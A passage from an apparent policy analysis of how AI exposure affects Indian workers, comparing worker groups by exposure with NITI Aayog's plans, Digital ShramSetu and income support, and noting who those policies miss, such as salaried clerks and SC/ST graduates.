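| Routine-heavy, little AI exposure (130 million) | Misses nearly all | Would reach the informal majority | Would help if other machines displace them |
| Routine-heavy and exposed (65 million) | Would reach call-centre and IT support staff | Would reach informal shop workers, but not most office clerks | Would help people who lose jobs |
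| Could benefit from AI (46 million) | Would reach those in technology | Would reach few professionals | Offer little unless they lose work |
| Exposed, but in neither group (35 million) | Would reach many programmers | Would reach few | Would help people who lose jobs |

The jobs roadmap covers about 10 million workers. Even if all of them have exposed jobs, they make up only about 7% of the 148 million exposed workers in the study. Most of the others work in shops, banks, schools and offices outside the technology sector. Digital ShramSetu would include street vendors, whom the study left out of its count.

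NITI Aayog's two plans most clearly leave out salaried clerks outside technology. The insurance clerk from the first section has a formal job, so the mission for informal workers is not meant for her, and the programme to produce AI specialists is unlikely to suit her if she is 45 and has typed claims for 20 years. Income support would help her if she were dismissed, but it would not help her daughter, who might have joined the same office if the insurer had not stopped hiring.

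AI courses would also do little for SC or ST graduates who work on building sites. *The Privilege of Exposure* recommends wider access to the occupations where AI could raise pay. Such access depends on how private employers recruit as well as on what graduates know.
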